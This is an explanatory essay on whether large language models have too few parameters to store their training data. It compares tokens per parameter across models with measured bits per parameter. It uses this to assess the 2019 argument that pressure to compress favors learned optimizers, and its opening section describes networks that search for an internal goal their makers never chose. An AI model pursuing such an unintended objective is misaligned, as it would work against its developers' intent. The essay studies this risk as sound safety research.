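# Are large neural networks short enough of parameters to be forced to compress what they learn?

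## The argument from compression, and what has to be checked

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, sets these numbers by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring its errors and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the errors. A language model is trained on stretches of text to predict what comes next.

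It is hard to tell from a network's parameters whether training has produced a large stock of remembered answers, many narrow rules, or a smaller number of general procedures that each serve many inputs. Researchers in AI safety care which it is because search is one such general procedure, and a network that searches for plans that best meet some internal goal might pursue a goal its makers never chose. A well-known argument holds that training favors compact solutions and that search is one. The argument looks strongest for a network too small to store its training data, since such a network must either compress or do badly. Yet for years researchers commonly described neural networks as having parameters to spare. Checking whether they do requires comparing quantities, so this section starts with the units.

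### Parameters, tokens, loss and storage

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/8 gives 3 bits, and 1 gives 0. Many papers use natural logarithms and measure loss in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens, and lower is better. If you have the model, the number of further bits you need to write the text down exactly is the loss in bits times the number of tokens.

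A network's storage capacity is the most information it can hold about its training data, again measured in bits and usually per parameter. It may differ from the 16 or 32 bits a computer uses to store each parameter.

In a toy language of eight words, a training text might consist of 1,000 words in random order. A model that has learned nothing gives each word a probability of 1/8, so it has a loss of 3 bits a word, or 3,000 bits in all. A network with 500 parameters that can each hold 2 bits has a capacity of 1,000 bits. Even if it used all of that to store the text, its loss could fall only to 2 bits a word. A network with 2,000 such parameters would be overparameterized, because it could hold 4,000 bits, enough to store the text outright and bring the loss to zero.

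If the eight words instead follow one another in a fixed cycle, a table of which word follows which has eight entries of 3 bits each. Those 24 bits, plus the machinery for reading them, are enough to predict everything after the first word. The small network can reach zero loss on this text only by finding something like the table. The large network might also find the table, or it might memorize 1,000 words in a row, and its size alone does not determine which.

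### The 2019 argument

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, defined an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it runs no search, so it is not an optimizer, although the person who designed it was. A trained network could be an optimizer, and Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. They worried that its objective might not be the intended one. If every door in an agent's training mazes is red, an agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things behave the same way in training, but they behave differently when the doors are blue.

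Why would training produce such a thing? Their argument from compression runs roughly like this:

1. Some tasks demand a very complex policy (a policy being the rule that takes the network from inputs to outputs).
2. Training methods generally lean toward policies of low complexity.
3. So, other things being equal, training on these tasks favors a highly compressed policy.
4. One way to compress a policy is to use the general structure of the task instead of memorizing the right output for each input.
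5. A search procedure does exactly this, since the network has to encode only how to look for a good policy and not the policy itself.
6. So training on these tasks leans toward learned optimizers.

They illustrate it with a maze. Writing down the route through one long maze means specifying every turn, whereas a procedure for finding a path through any maze is fairly short. If training selects for short descriptions, it might therefore find a general maze-solver even though it only ever saw one maze. This depends on the maze being long. Memorizing the route through a thousand two-way forks takes 1,000 bits, but a route through ten forks takes only 10 bits, which is too few for a search procedure. The data must also have structure. Hubinger and colleagues note that a classifier that has to learn random noise gains nothing from compression.

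The weakest step in the argument is the one from "compressed" to "search". The premises establish at most that search is one compressed policy among others, such as the toy table of eight words.

Hubinger and colleagues named three sources for the claimed bias of training toward low complexity. First, a network's size sets what they call a "hard limit" on the functions it can represent, so training will get as much performance as it can from the available capacity. Second, the training setup can explicitly penalize complexity, or the architecture can constrain it, for example by making different parts of the network share weights. Third, networks have an implicit bias toward simple functions even when nobody penalizes complex ones. Spare parameters would remove only the hard limit. They might even make search more likely, because a larger network can represent a wider range of algorithms,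 including learned optimizers.

The paper contains a companion argument that does not depend on compression. Suppose an environment has *N* different situations, each requiring its own policy. Training has *P* bits of selection to spend, and it costs *f*(*x*) of them to build a network that can do *x* bits of selection for itself when it runs. What is left of *P* gets spread over all *N* situations, while the network can point the whole of *x* at whichever one it is in. The best *x* is then the one that maximizes

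(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Setting the derivative to zero gives *f*′(*x*) = *N*. Adding another bit of search to the network is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than *N* bits of training to build, so more varied environments favor more search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its least realistic assumption is that each situation needs a completely separate policy. A commenter on the forum version of the paper pointed out that GPT-2, an early language model, did well on many tasks with a single policy of predicting text.

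Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on description length to favor learned optimizers and a penalty on computing time to disfavor them, because search can be described briefly but is slow to run. The forum post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) emphasizes this slowness. According to the post, training might still select for search in settings like randomized mazes, where there are no shortcuts and search therefore takes little or no extra time.

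### Would a larger network still search?

Hubinger and colleagues also published this part of their paper as a forum post, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), which used chess and Go as evidence for search. The best programs of the time, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, combined a network with a tree search written by programmers, and the post argued that a network playing chess well on its own would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. A commenter objected that, with enough time and space, a learning agent turns into a lookup table, which can encode perfect chess. Short of that extreme, the commenter expected that a sufficiently large network, trained with all of the world's computing resources, could play chess well from a very large bundle of learned heuristics. The commenter also suspected that if some present network does search, you could make it larger, repeat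 the same training, and find that it no longer did.

This reverses the compression argument. A network would fall back on search when it is short of parameters, and developers keep adding parameters.

One of the post's authors accepted the point about lookup tables and added a footnote restricting the claim to "reasonable computational constraints". The author treated the rest as a matter of degree, saying that heuristics do quite well, some search does better, and more search does better still. The author believed that AlphaZero without its tree search played at about International Master level, which is very strong but not superhuman.

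Another commenter proposed a game that heuristics seemingly cannot play. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and after each move SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, replaces the string with an unrecognizable one. After ten turns, the first bit of the result decides the winner. The scrambling leaves no patterns to learn, but if the string starts empty, the game has only 1,023 positions in which a player has to move, and a table with one bit for each would play it perfectly without trying out sequences of moves. Only the commenter's alternative version, a one-player game that starts from a random string, rules out such a table, because no table could cover all the starting strings. The original objector then limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, while admitting to having no definition of them. I think the exchange showed that a large enough table can replace search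 whenever there are few enough cases to store.

Evan Hubinger's *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) argues that a larger network can be simpler than a smaller one. The argument rests on double descent, the finding that error on new data can rise and then fall again as networks grow past the size at which they fit their training data perfectly. Of two networks that both fit it perfectly, the larger does better on new data. The training data can't explain that difference, so it must come from the biases of the training process. If those biases amount to a preference for simplicity, the larger network has found the simpler solution, and the pull toward compressed policies persists as networks grow.

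Much depends on that "if". John Maxwell, commenting on the post, distinguished two meanings of "simple": a function can be smooth, or it can have a short description. A penalty on large weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description, while storing the weights at lower precision shortens the description without making the function smoother. The case for search assumes that gradient descent prefers functions with short descriptions. If it prefers smooth functions instead, it is not clear why it should find search.

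Hubinger also limited the claim to networks with zero training error, and allowed that among networks that fall short of this, a larger one can be more complex. Shah answered that powerful AI systems would probably be "severely underparameterized", in which case the behavior of networks that fit all their training data hardly matters. Shah also didn't think the case for learned optimizers should depend on the claim, since human brains are underparameterized too and should count as learned optimizers.

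A network short of parameters is forced to compress what it learns. If a network has parameters to spare, the compression argument depends on whether training prefers short descriptions anyway, and the objector's view that the network learns an ever larger bundle of heuristics becomes a serious alternative. Which case applies depends on the networks that people actually train.

### Why networks seemed to have parameters to spare

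The belief that neural networks have spare parameters owes much to one experiment. Zhang, Bengio, Hardt and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, trained ordinary image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, with the labels replaced by random ones. The pictures gave no clue to these labels, so a network could learn them only by memorizing. One network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random labels, but did no better than chance on new pictures. Trained on the true labels, the same kind of network generalized well. This counted against the older view that a model able to fit noise will generalize badly, and many people concluded that neural networks have far more capacity than they need.

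The result was sound for its time and data, but the task required little storage. A random choice among ten classes carries about 3.3 bits, so all 50,000 labels take about 166,000 bits, or about a tenth of a bit per parameter. The network also had to store enough about the pictures to tell them apart, but not the pictures themselves. For a language model, every token of the training text is in effect a label, and there are far more tokens than the experiment had labels. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a language model could memorize its own training data. It also shows what a network can do when memorizing is the only option, which is not evidence of what it does when the data have structure.

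### Three questions that people run together

One question is whether a network can store its training data. That depends on whether its parameters can hold as much information as the data contains. People who call a network "overparameterized" are claiming that they can.

If a network has too few parameters to store everything it learns separately, it may predict worse, dropping rare facts and keeping common ones, or use the same parameters for several purposes, or both. The shortage forces some compromise but doesn't determine which one.

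When parameters do serve several purposes, we still have to check whether they form a reusable algorithm, meaning one learned procedure that serves many different inputs, and whether that algorithm is a search. Unrelated facts can share weights without having any procedure in common. Many reusable algorithms also don't search. For example, the method children learn at school for adding long numbers is compact and general, but it just follows fixed steps. Writing after OpenAI had released its o-series models, which reason at length before they answer, Shah similarly distinguished getting better results by thinking longer from having an explicit goal that someone could replace while the search stays the same. Shah seriously doubted that the first transformative AI systems would be learned optimizers in that second, stronger sense.

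The first step is to compare the number of training tokens with the number of parameters. To interpret that comparison, we need to measure how many bits a parameter can hold. The next step is to examine what networks keep when the data exceed their capacity. Scaling laws, which are fitted equations that predict loss from network size and the amount of data, offer a separate test, because if a network is short of parameters, part of its loss should fall only when the network grows. We can also reduce the precision of a trained network's weights, or remove some of them, to measure how much its performance drops, and look inside its layers for signs of crowding. The evidence is harder to interpret because weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, can favor compact solutions even in a network with spare capacity, and developers who train on the same text several times may be restoring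 spare capacity. The question of algorithms comes after these tests, and counting parameters can't answer it.

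## Counting training tokens against parameters

A network's tokens per parameter is its number of training tokens divided by its number of parameters. Both numbers can be counted in several ways, and for some current models the choice changes the result thirtyfold.

### From two tokens per parameter to two thousand

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. That was normal for the time. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) lists five of the largest language models of the period, including GPT-3, and all five were trained on between 0.5 and 1.7 tokens per parameter. An earlier scaling law had implied that most of any extra computing budget should go into making models larger, so developers built ever larger networks and trained nearly all of them on roughly the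 same amount of text.

Hoffmann and colleagues thought this was a poor use of money. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a fixed budget can pay for training a large network on little text or a small one on a lot. From more than 400 training runs, they estimated that a given budget achieves the lowest loss at about 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It cost about as much to train as Gopher, a model four times its size trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test, scoring 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

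Developers then went far past 20 tokens per parameter. *Hyperloop Transformers* (Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim, 2026) cites Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (about 1,900 per parameter), and OLMo 3 7B, which was trained on 6 trillion (about 860 per parameter). Larger models were trained on fewer tokens per parameter. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) puts Llama 3 70B, also trained on 15 trillion tokens, at a little over ten times the Chinchilla ratio.

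The image classifier that memorized random labels had about 32 parameters per training picture, while Llama 3 8B has one parameter per 1,900 training tokens.

### Why developers overtrain

Training on 20 tokens per parameter minimizes loss for a given training budget, but the developer also has to pay to run the model, and that cost depends on its number of parameters, not on how much text it was trained on.

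Training Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same number of operations could have trained a network of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate implies that this network would have had a lower loss. But generating a token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, so the larger network would need nearly ten times as many operations per token. Generating text would take more operations than training did after about 5 trillion tokens for the larger network, and after about 45 trillion for the 8-billion-parameter model. A company that expects heavy use therefore has good reason to choose the smaller model.

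Memory also limits a model's size. As Zeitoun and colleagues note, a modern smartphone has 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory, and at the usual 16 bits per parameter an 8-billion-parameter model would fill 16 gigabytes by itself. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open models built by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The smallest, designed for phones, has about a billion parameters, and its weights take up 2.2 gigabytes.

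More training text keeps improving a small model, but by less and less. Zeitoun and colleagues trained an ordinary network of 238 million parameters on 12.5 billion tokens and a similar one on 100 billion. With eight times the text, the loss fell from 3.87 to 3.60 bits per token, calculated from their perplexity scores (perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits).

*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to use about 20 to 27% more training compute. One feeds the network's final-layer state for each token into its input for the next, which leaves the network's size almost unchanged. The other trains a larger network. The paper's fitted scaling law predicts a lower loss for the larger network in every case, but that network needs proportionally more compute for each token it generates. So developers who overtrain choose to make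 parameters scarce, because they would rather process more text once, in training, than run a larger network every time someone uses the model.

### A tally of 257 models

Huang and colleagues also collected 257 base models (models before any later training for chat or particular tasks) whose developers state both parameter and token counts, and checked each against its source. They separate dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some.

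| Type and size of model | Median training tokens per parameter | Multiple of Chinchilla's 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, below 1 billion parameters | about 6,800 | 340 |
| Dense, 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 | 52 |
| Dense, 10 to 100 billion | 210 | about 10 |
| Mixture-of-experts, per active parameter | 1,640 | 82 |

The ratio falls as dense models grow, largely because developers train models of very different sizes on similar amounts of text. The K2 Team trained its 3.7B, 7B and 32B models on the same 22 trillion tokens, or about 4,300, 2,400 and 630 tokens per parameter.

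These counts include repeats, since many developers now train on their best text several times. That changes little for small dense models. If every model in the 1-to-10-billion-parameter group had trained on its text four times, the median would still be 260 different tokens per parameter. A more serious limit is that the tally covers only developers who publish both token and parameter counts.

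### Active and total parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many parallel blocks of parameters called experts, and a small learned router picks a few of them for each token. Beam, an open model that the company Reflection released in November 2026, has 256 experts in each such layer and uses 8 of them per token. Beam has 501 billion parameters in total but activates only 23.4 billion for any one token, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Which of these two counts should the number of training tokens be divided by?

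The table gives both answers for Beam, for the two mixture-of-experts models in the K2 family, and for two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The token counts cover pretraining, the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
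|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 670 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 110 | 2,500 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 379 billion | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 40 | 640 |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 37 billion | 4.7 billion | 22 trillion | 590 | 4,700 |
| Beam | 501 billion | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 47 | 1,000 |

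All five models were trained on at least 30 times as many tokens per active parameter as Chinchilla. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matches Chinchilla's ratio if we count total parameters instead. Beam comes close on total parameters if we also count only its 13.7 trillion unique tokens, which is 27 per parameter.

The active count is the right one for estimating computation, because only active parameters are used in the arithmetic. Reflection used it this way before its main run, when it tested each proposed change on a series of smaller models and held tokens per active parameter constant across the series.

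The total parameter count is a better guide than the active count to how much a model can store. An expert that most tokens never reach can still hold a fact, which is available when the router sends the right token there. Mixtral 8x7B, an earlier model, has 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that its computation depends on the active parameters and its stored knowledge depends on the total. Developers build on the same assumption. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model, states that raising the number of experts per layer from 192 to 256 increased total capacity while the active count stayed at 33 billion.

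There is some evidence for the rule. The K2 Team trained its 36B-A4B model and its dense 32B model on the same data. The two have about the same total number of parameters, but the sparse model has only a seventh as many active ones. It matched the dense model or came within a few points of it on every benchmark. The sparse model also has a modified attention mechanism, which complicates the comparison, but a dense model with under 5 billion parameters would not normally be expected to keep up with one of 32 billion.

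The experiments in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) deliberately hold the number of active parameters fixed. In one series, every model had 82 million active parameters and a budget of 1.6 billion tokens, while total parameters ranged from 82 million to 765 million. The paper finds that mixture-of-experts models overfit more than dense ones when training text repeats, meaning that they learn the particular text at the expense of predicting new text. This would be hard to explain if only active parameters could store information.

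A third piece of evidence puts the effective size somewhat below the total. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) measured how accurately a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity, could tell true statements from false ones. For one mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, the probe's error was 0.044. The expected error for a dense model of the same family is 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion. A second model's effective size also fell between its active and total parameter counts, and both models were closer to the total on a logarithmic scale. The evidence covers only two models, and a probe's accuracy is only an indirect sign of storage. Still, the result is what we would expect if some knowledge has to be available for every token, since the experts that a token doesn't reach can't supply it.

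Huang and colleagues describe today's models as far from the regime in which unique data is scarce relative to model size. That is clearly true of dense models, but for the largest mixture-of-experts models it depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. Their experiments ranged from 12.5 to 400 unique tokens per parameter, and Beam's 27 per total parameter is near the low end of that range. The newest large models may have even fewer. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). It would need 56 trillion tokens to reach 20 per total parameter.

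Total and active parameter counts depend on whether developers include the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers and back. The K2 Team's 3.7B model has 3.8 billion parameters without them and 5.1 billion with them, which gives either 5,800 or 4,300 training tokens per parameter. The 32-billion-parameter model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) has 3.3 billion active parameters without the input embeddings and 3.8 billion with them.

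The ratio for DeepSeek's newer model depends on which parameters are counted. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 552 billion parameters in the main network and another 196 billion in a separate memory module that the network uses sparingly. The model activates 8 billion parameters per token while reading a prompt and 16 billion while writing. It was trained on 45 trillion tokens, some of which represent pieces of images. That is 60 tokens per parameter with the memory module included and 82 without it, or 5,600 per parameter active in reading and 2,800 per parameter active in writing. The figure of 60 is the right one for judging how much the model can store, because it includes the memory module.

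### What the ratio leaves out

Developers cut text into tokens in different ways, so a token is not a fixed amount of text. The model Motif 3 uses unusually long tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the model's 12.5 trillion training tokens would be more than 15 trillion under any of the other schemes it compared. Comparisons of token counts across models can therefore be off by 20% or more.

Duplicates are a larger problem, because a second copy of a page adds as many tokens as the first but almost nothing new to store. Reflection began with 245 billion raw web pages and had 97 billion documents left after extracting the text and removing exact copies. A developer who didn't remove copies could report a much higher ratio of tokens to parameters for the same information.

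Synthetic text, written by a language model, raises a similar difficulty. About 10 trillion of the tokens the K2 Team prepared for pretraining are synthetic, and they include rewrites of existing text. Ten rewrites of a page contain little more information about the world than the page itself. To reproduce them exactly, a network would also have to store the generating model's arbitrary choices of wording, but learning those would not help it predict anything else.

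After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Reflection generated more than 100 million attempts for Beam in four weeks. Their tokens don't belong in the 23.8 trillion total, because Beam wrote most of them itself. Mainly the tasks and the scores are new to the network. If each score were pass or fail, 100 million of them would carry at most 100 million bits, or about 0.0002 bits per total parameter. Reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior a great deal, but it gives the network little new information to store.

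The ratio of training tokens to parameters usually cannot be calculated for the most capable closed models, because their developers generally publish neither number. Amazon, for instance, had not disclosed the parameter counts of its Nova models by March 2026, and *Nova (Amazon)*, a wiki page on systems-analysis.ru, calls this typical of closed commercial models. Outsiders have tried to estimate model sizes from how many obscure facts a model can recall. Without published counts, we can only guess that closed models resemble the large open ones, but the guess is reasonable because their developers face the same costs.

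Most importantly, tokens take different numbers of bits to store. Once a network has learned the general patterns of a language, many tokens are nearly certain from what came before and take almost no bits, while a rare name or a phone number can take dozens. Even at an average of 1 bit per token, a low estimate that favors the idea of spare capacity, Llama 3 8B would need about 1,900 bits per parameter to store all its training text, and computers normally use only 16 or 32 bits for each parameter. Correcting for duplicates could not plausibly make up the difference, so a small dense model of this kind cannot be overparameterized. On the same assumption, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need about 21 bits per total parameter, so whether it is overparameterized depends on how many bits a parameter can really hold.

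## Measuring how many bits a parameter can store

The 16 or 32 bits that a computer uses for each parameter are only an upper limit on what the parameter can store. Training cannot choose every digit because it moves the parameters in small steps, and many different settings of the parameters make the same predictions. To measure how much a parameter stores in practice, researchers train networks to memorize data and check how much of it they retain.

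Ordinary text is a poor choice for this test. A network can predict a sentence well because it stored the sentence or because it knows English, and it is hard to work out how many bits came from each.

### Training on random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much can language models memorize?*, got around this by training networks on strings of random tokens. One random string gives no clue to another, so a network that predicts a training string better than chance must have stored something about it. The procedure goes like this:

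1. Draw *n* strings of *T* tokens, choosing each token independently and with equal probability from a vocabulary of *V* tokens. Each string then carries *T* log₂ *V* bits, and no code can do better on average.
2. Train a network on the strings for a long time. Morris and colleagues used a million training steps.
3. Add up the network's loss over each string *x*. The sum, −log₂ *p*(*x*), is the string's code length, the further bits you need to write it down.
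4. Subtract the code length from *T* log₂ *V*. The difference is what the network has stored about that string. If it is negative, count it as zero.
5. Add up the differences over all the strings, then repeat with larger *n* until the total stops rising. Divide the highest total by the number of parameters, *P*.

As a formula, the capacity in bits per parameter is

*c* = (1/*P*) × max over *n* of Σ max(0, *T* log₂ *V* + log₂ *p*(*x*)),

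where the sum runs over the *n* training strings.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, followed the same procedure with strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, since 2¹¹ = 2,048, so each string carries 704. If a network's loss over one of these strings adds up to 204 bits, it has stored 500 bits of the string. In one test, they let only 197,000 parameters change and used training sets of 1.4, 2.9 and 5.8 million bits. The network stored 620,000, 620,000 and 653,000 bits, respectively. Four times as much data raised the total by only 5%, so the network was nearly full at a little over 3 bits per parameter. As a control, they scored 1,024 random strings that the network had never seen and found less than a quarter of a bit stored about each.

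Morris and colleagues applied the procedure to transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They measured 3.51 bits per parameter for weights in 16-bit precision and 3.83 in 32-bit precision, and estimate about 3.6 overall. At that rate, 20 million parameters hold about 72 million bits, or 9 megabytes. Doubling the precision added only 9% to the capacity, so precision can't be the main limit. Tan and colleagues later measured 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained all the weights of a network with 2.2 million parameters.

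### From less than 1 bit to about 5

The oldest figure for bits per parameter comes from theory. A perceptron is a single layer of weights in which each output adds up its weighted inputs and returns 0 or 1. With *N* inputs and *N* outputs, it has *N*² weights and can learn arbitrary outputs for 2*N* different input patterns, a result usually credited to Thomas Cover (1965) and Elizabeth Gardner (1988). Each pattern has *N* output bits, so the perceptron can store 2*N*² bits, or 2 per weight.

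Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, wondered whether something similar held for recurrent networks, which process their input step by step and carry a memory forward. They drew *b* random inputs, gave each a random label of 0 or 1, and trained networks to reproduce the labels. If a network gets a fraction *p* of them right, it has stored

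*b* × (1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)) bits.

The number of bits stored ranges from zero for a network that guesses to *b* for one that gets every label right. A network that gets 90% of 1,000 labels right has stored 531 bits, because you would need the other 469 to find and correct its errors. An automatic tuner chose *b* and the training settings to maximize the number of bits stored, typically after hundreds or thousands of complete training runs for each combination of network type and size. The six types of recurrent network stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, about 5 on average.

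In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much factual information models can store, instead of using arbitrary strings. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained language models on short biographies. One person's details take about 48 bits to specify, and the name takes a few more. They used how accurately a trained model reproduced the details to calculate a lower bound on the number of bits it stored. All the architectures they tested came close to 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model needs roughly 500 million parameters to store the billion or so bits about 20 million people.

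Much of the spread comes from how long people trained their networks. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 1 bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times, and reached 2 bits only after about 1,000 times. The 2.2-million-parameter network that Tan and colleagues trained stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, when the amount was still rising slowly.

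Uneven repetition has a similar effect. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits each, showing some strings far more often than others, much as some facts appear far more often on the web. In their longer runs, the most common string appeared about 4 million times and the rarest about 40 times. These networks held only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. Nguyen and colleagues counted a string as memorized once the network predicted 90% of its bits, so partly learned strings added nothing to the total. The loss was also still falling slowly when training ended.

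The figure also depends on which parameters one counts. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer transformers on random facts such as "Paris, capital of, France" and searched for the narrowest network that could memorize them all. Between 45 and 49,920 facts, the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so they conclude that capacity grows exponentially with width. But this leaves out the embedding table, which has a row for every entity and so grows with the dataset. The largest dataset contained about 700,000 bits, and the rest of the network had 4,617 parameters. Storing all the facts there would take about 150 bits per parameter, several times what a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must have been in the table. When they counted every parameter, they got 2.04 to 2.19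 bits each for the six largest datasets, about the same as Allen-Zhu and Li, and 0.72 to 1.80 for the smallest networks.

Tan and colleagues measured storage in adapters, which are small sets of new weights that developers add to a finished model and train while the original weights stay frozen. When the frozen model was small, each adapter weight held between 2.0 and 3.4 bits. With two larger models from the open Qwen2.5 family, the figure never rose above 2.5 and again started at 2.0. An adapter of about 37,000 parameters held 3.06 bits per parameter in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, but only 2.03 in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. An adapter can affect the output only through the frozen network around it, and that network makes some positions more useful for storage than others.

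The lowest single figure, 0.785 bits per parameter, comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026), a study of how quickly small transformers memorize and generalize. Song and Ye estimated capacity using networks with only about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters. They trained them with strong weight decay and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Both make it harder to store arbitrary details. Song and Ye also scored just one label per example, while Morris and colleagues scored every token, but this probably matters less, because Collins and colleagues scored one label per input and got the highest figure of all. The small size, weight decay and dropout are more likely causes of the low figure, although Song and Ye did not measure capacity without them. Their figure suits their own experiments but is a poor guide to large language models.

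| Measurement | What the network stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Cover and Gardner (theory) | Arbitrary outputs of a perceptron | 2 |
| Collins and colleagues | Random labels, in recurrent networks | about 5 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, in transformers | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights trained | Random strings | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | Random strings | 2.0 to 3.4 |
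| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 2 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, larger datasets, counting embeddings | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random strings, some repeated far more than others | 0.5 to 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels, in very small transformers | 0.785 |

### What the weights could hold in principle

If a trained network has stored 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights can hold at least that much. They might be able to hold more, because training may not have found the best weights. All the trained figures in the table are therefore lower bounds.

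It is uncertain how much the measured capacity would rise with better training. Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier studies tuned their settings too little and stopped too soon. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters needed outside the embedding table grew faster than the number of facts. When they tuned more settings, including weight decay and the learning-rate schedule, it grew more slowly than the number of facts. Even so, with careful tuning and up to 40,000 exposures per fact, their total stayed at around 2 bits per parameter once they counted the embeddings. Tan and colleagues' gains from longer training were also shrinking, to between 2 and 7% for each doubling of training length.

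A network can't store more bits of random data than its parameters contain. If it has *P* parameters of *k* bits each, there are only 2^(*kP*) ways to set them. A random dataset of *N* bits could be any of 2^*N* equally likely datasets, and the network needs a different setting to reproduce each one, so *kP* must be at least *N*. A network with 16-bit weights can therefore store at most 16 bits of random data per parameter, however well it is trained.

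One theoretical result seems to contradict this. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that, apart from logarithmic factors, about √*N* parameters are enough for a transformer to memorize *N* facts. By that formula, a million random yes-or-no facts would fit into about 1,000 parameters. But each parameter would then have to hold about 1,000 bits, so the construction can work only with weights far more precise than the 16- or 32-bit weights of real networks. For real networks, the plausible capacity lies between the roughly 3.6 bits per parameter that training has achieved in transformers, or perhaps the 5 in recurrent networks, and the 16 or 32 bits in each weight.

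### An information budget

With a figure for capacity, we can compare what a network can store with what its training text contains. Let *T* now stand for the number of training tokens, and *h* for the unpredictable content per token, meaning the bits that a network can't work out from general patterns and must store if it is to reproduce the text. The text then demands *T* × *h* bits and the network can supply *P* × *c*, so the ratio of demand to capacity is

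(*T* × *h*) / (*P* × *c*).

Suppose that *h* is 2 bits per token and *c* is 3.6 bits per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3 8B, can hold 29 billion bits. Its training text contains 30 trillion bits, about 1,000 times as many as it can hold. A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 15.5 trillion tokens can hold 3.6 trillion bits, and its text contains 31 trillion, about 9 times its capacity. That model has 15.5 training tokens per parameter, not far below the 21 per total parameter of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

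On these assumptions, a network can store all its training text if it is trained on fewer than *c*/*h* = 1.8 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7, so on paper the largest language models of 2020 had roughly enough parameters to store their training text, although GPT-3 saw most of that text far too few times to store it all. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the limit.

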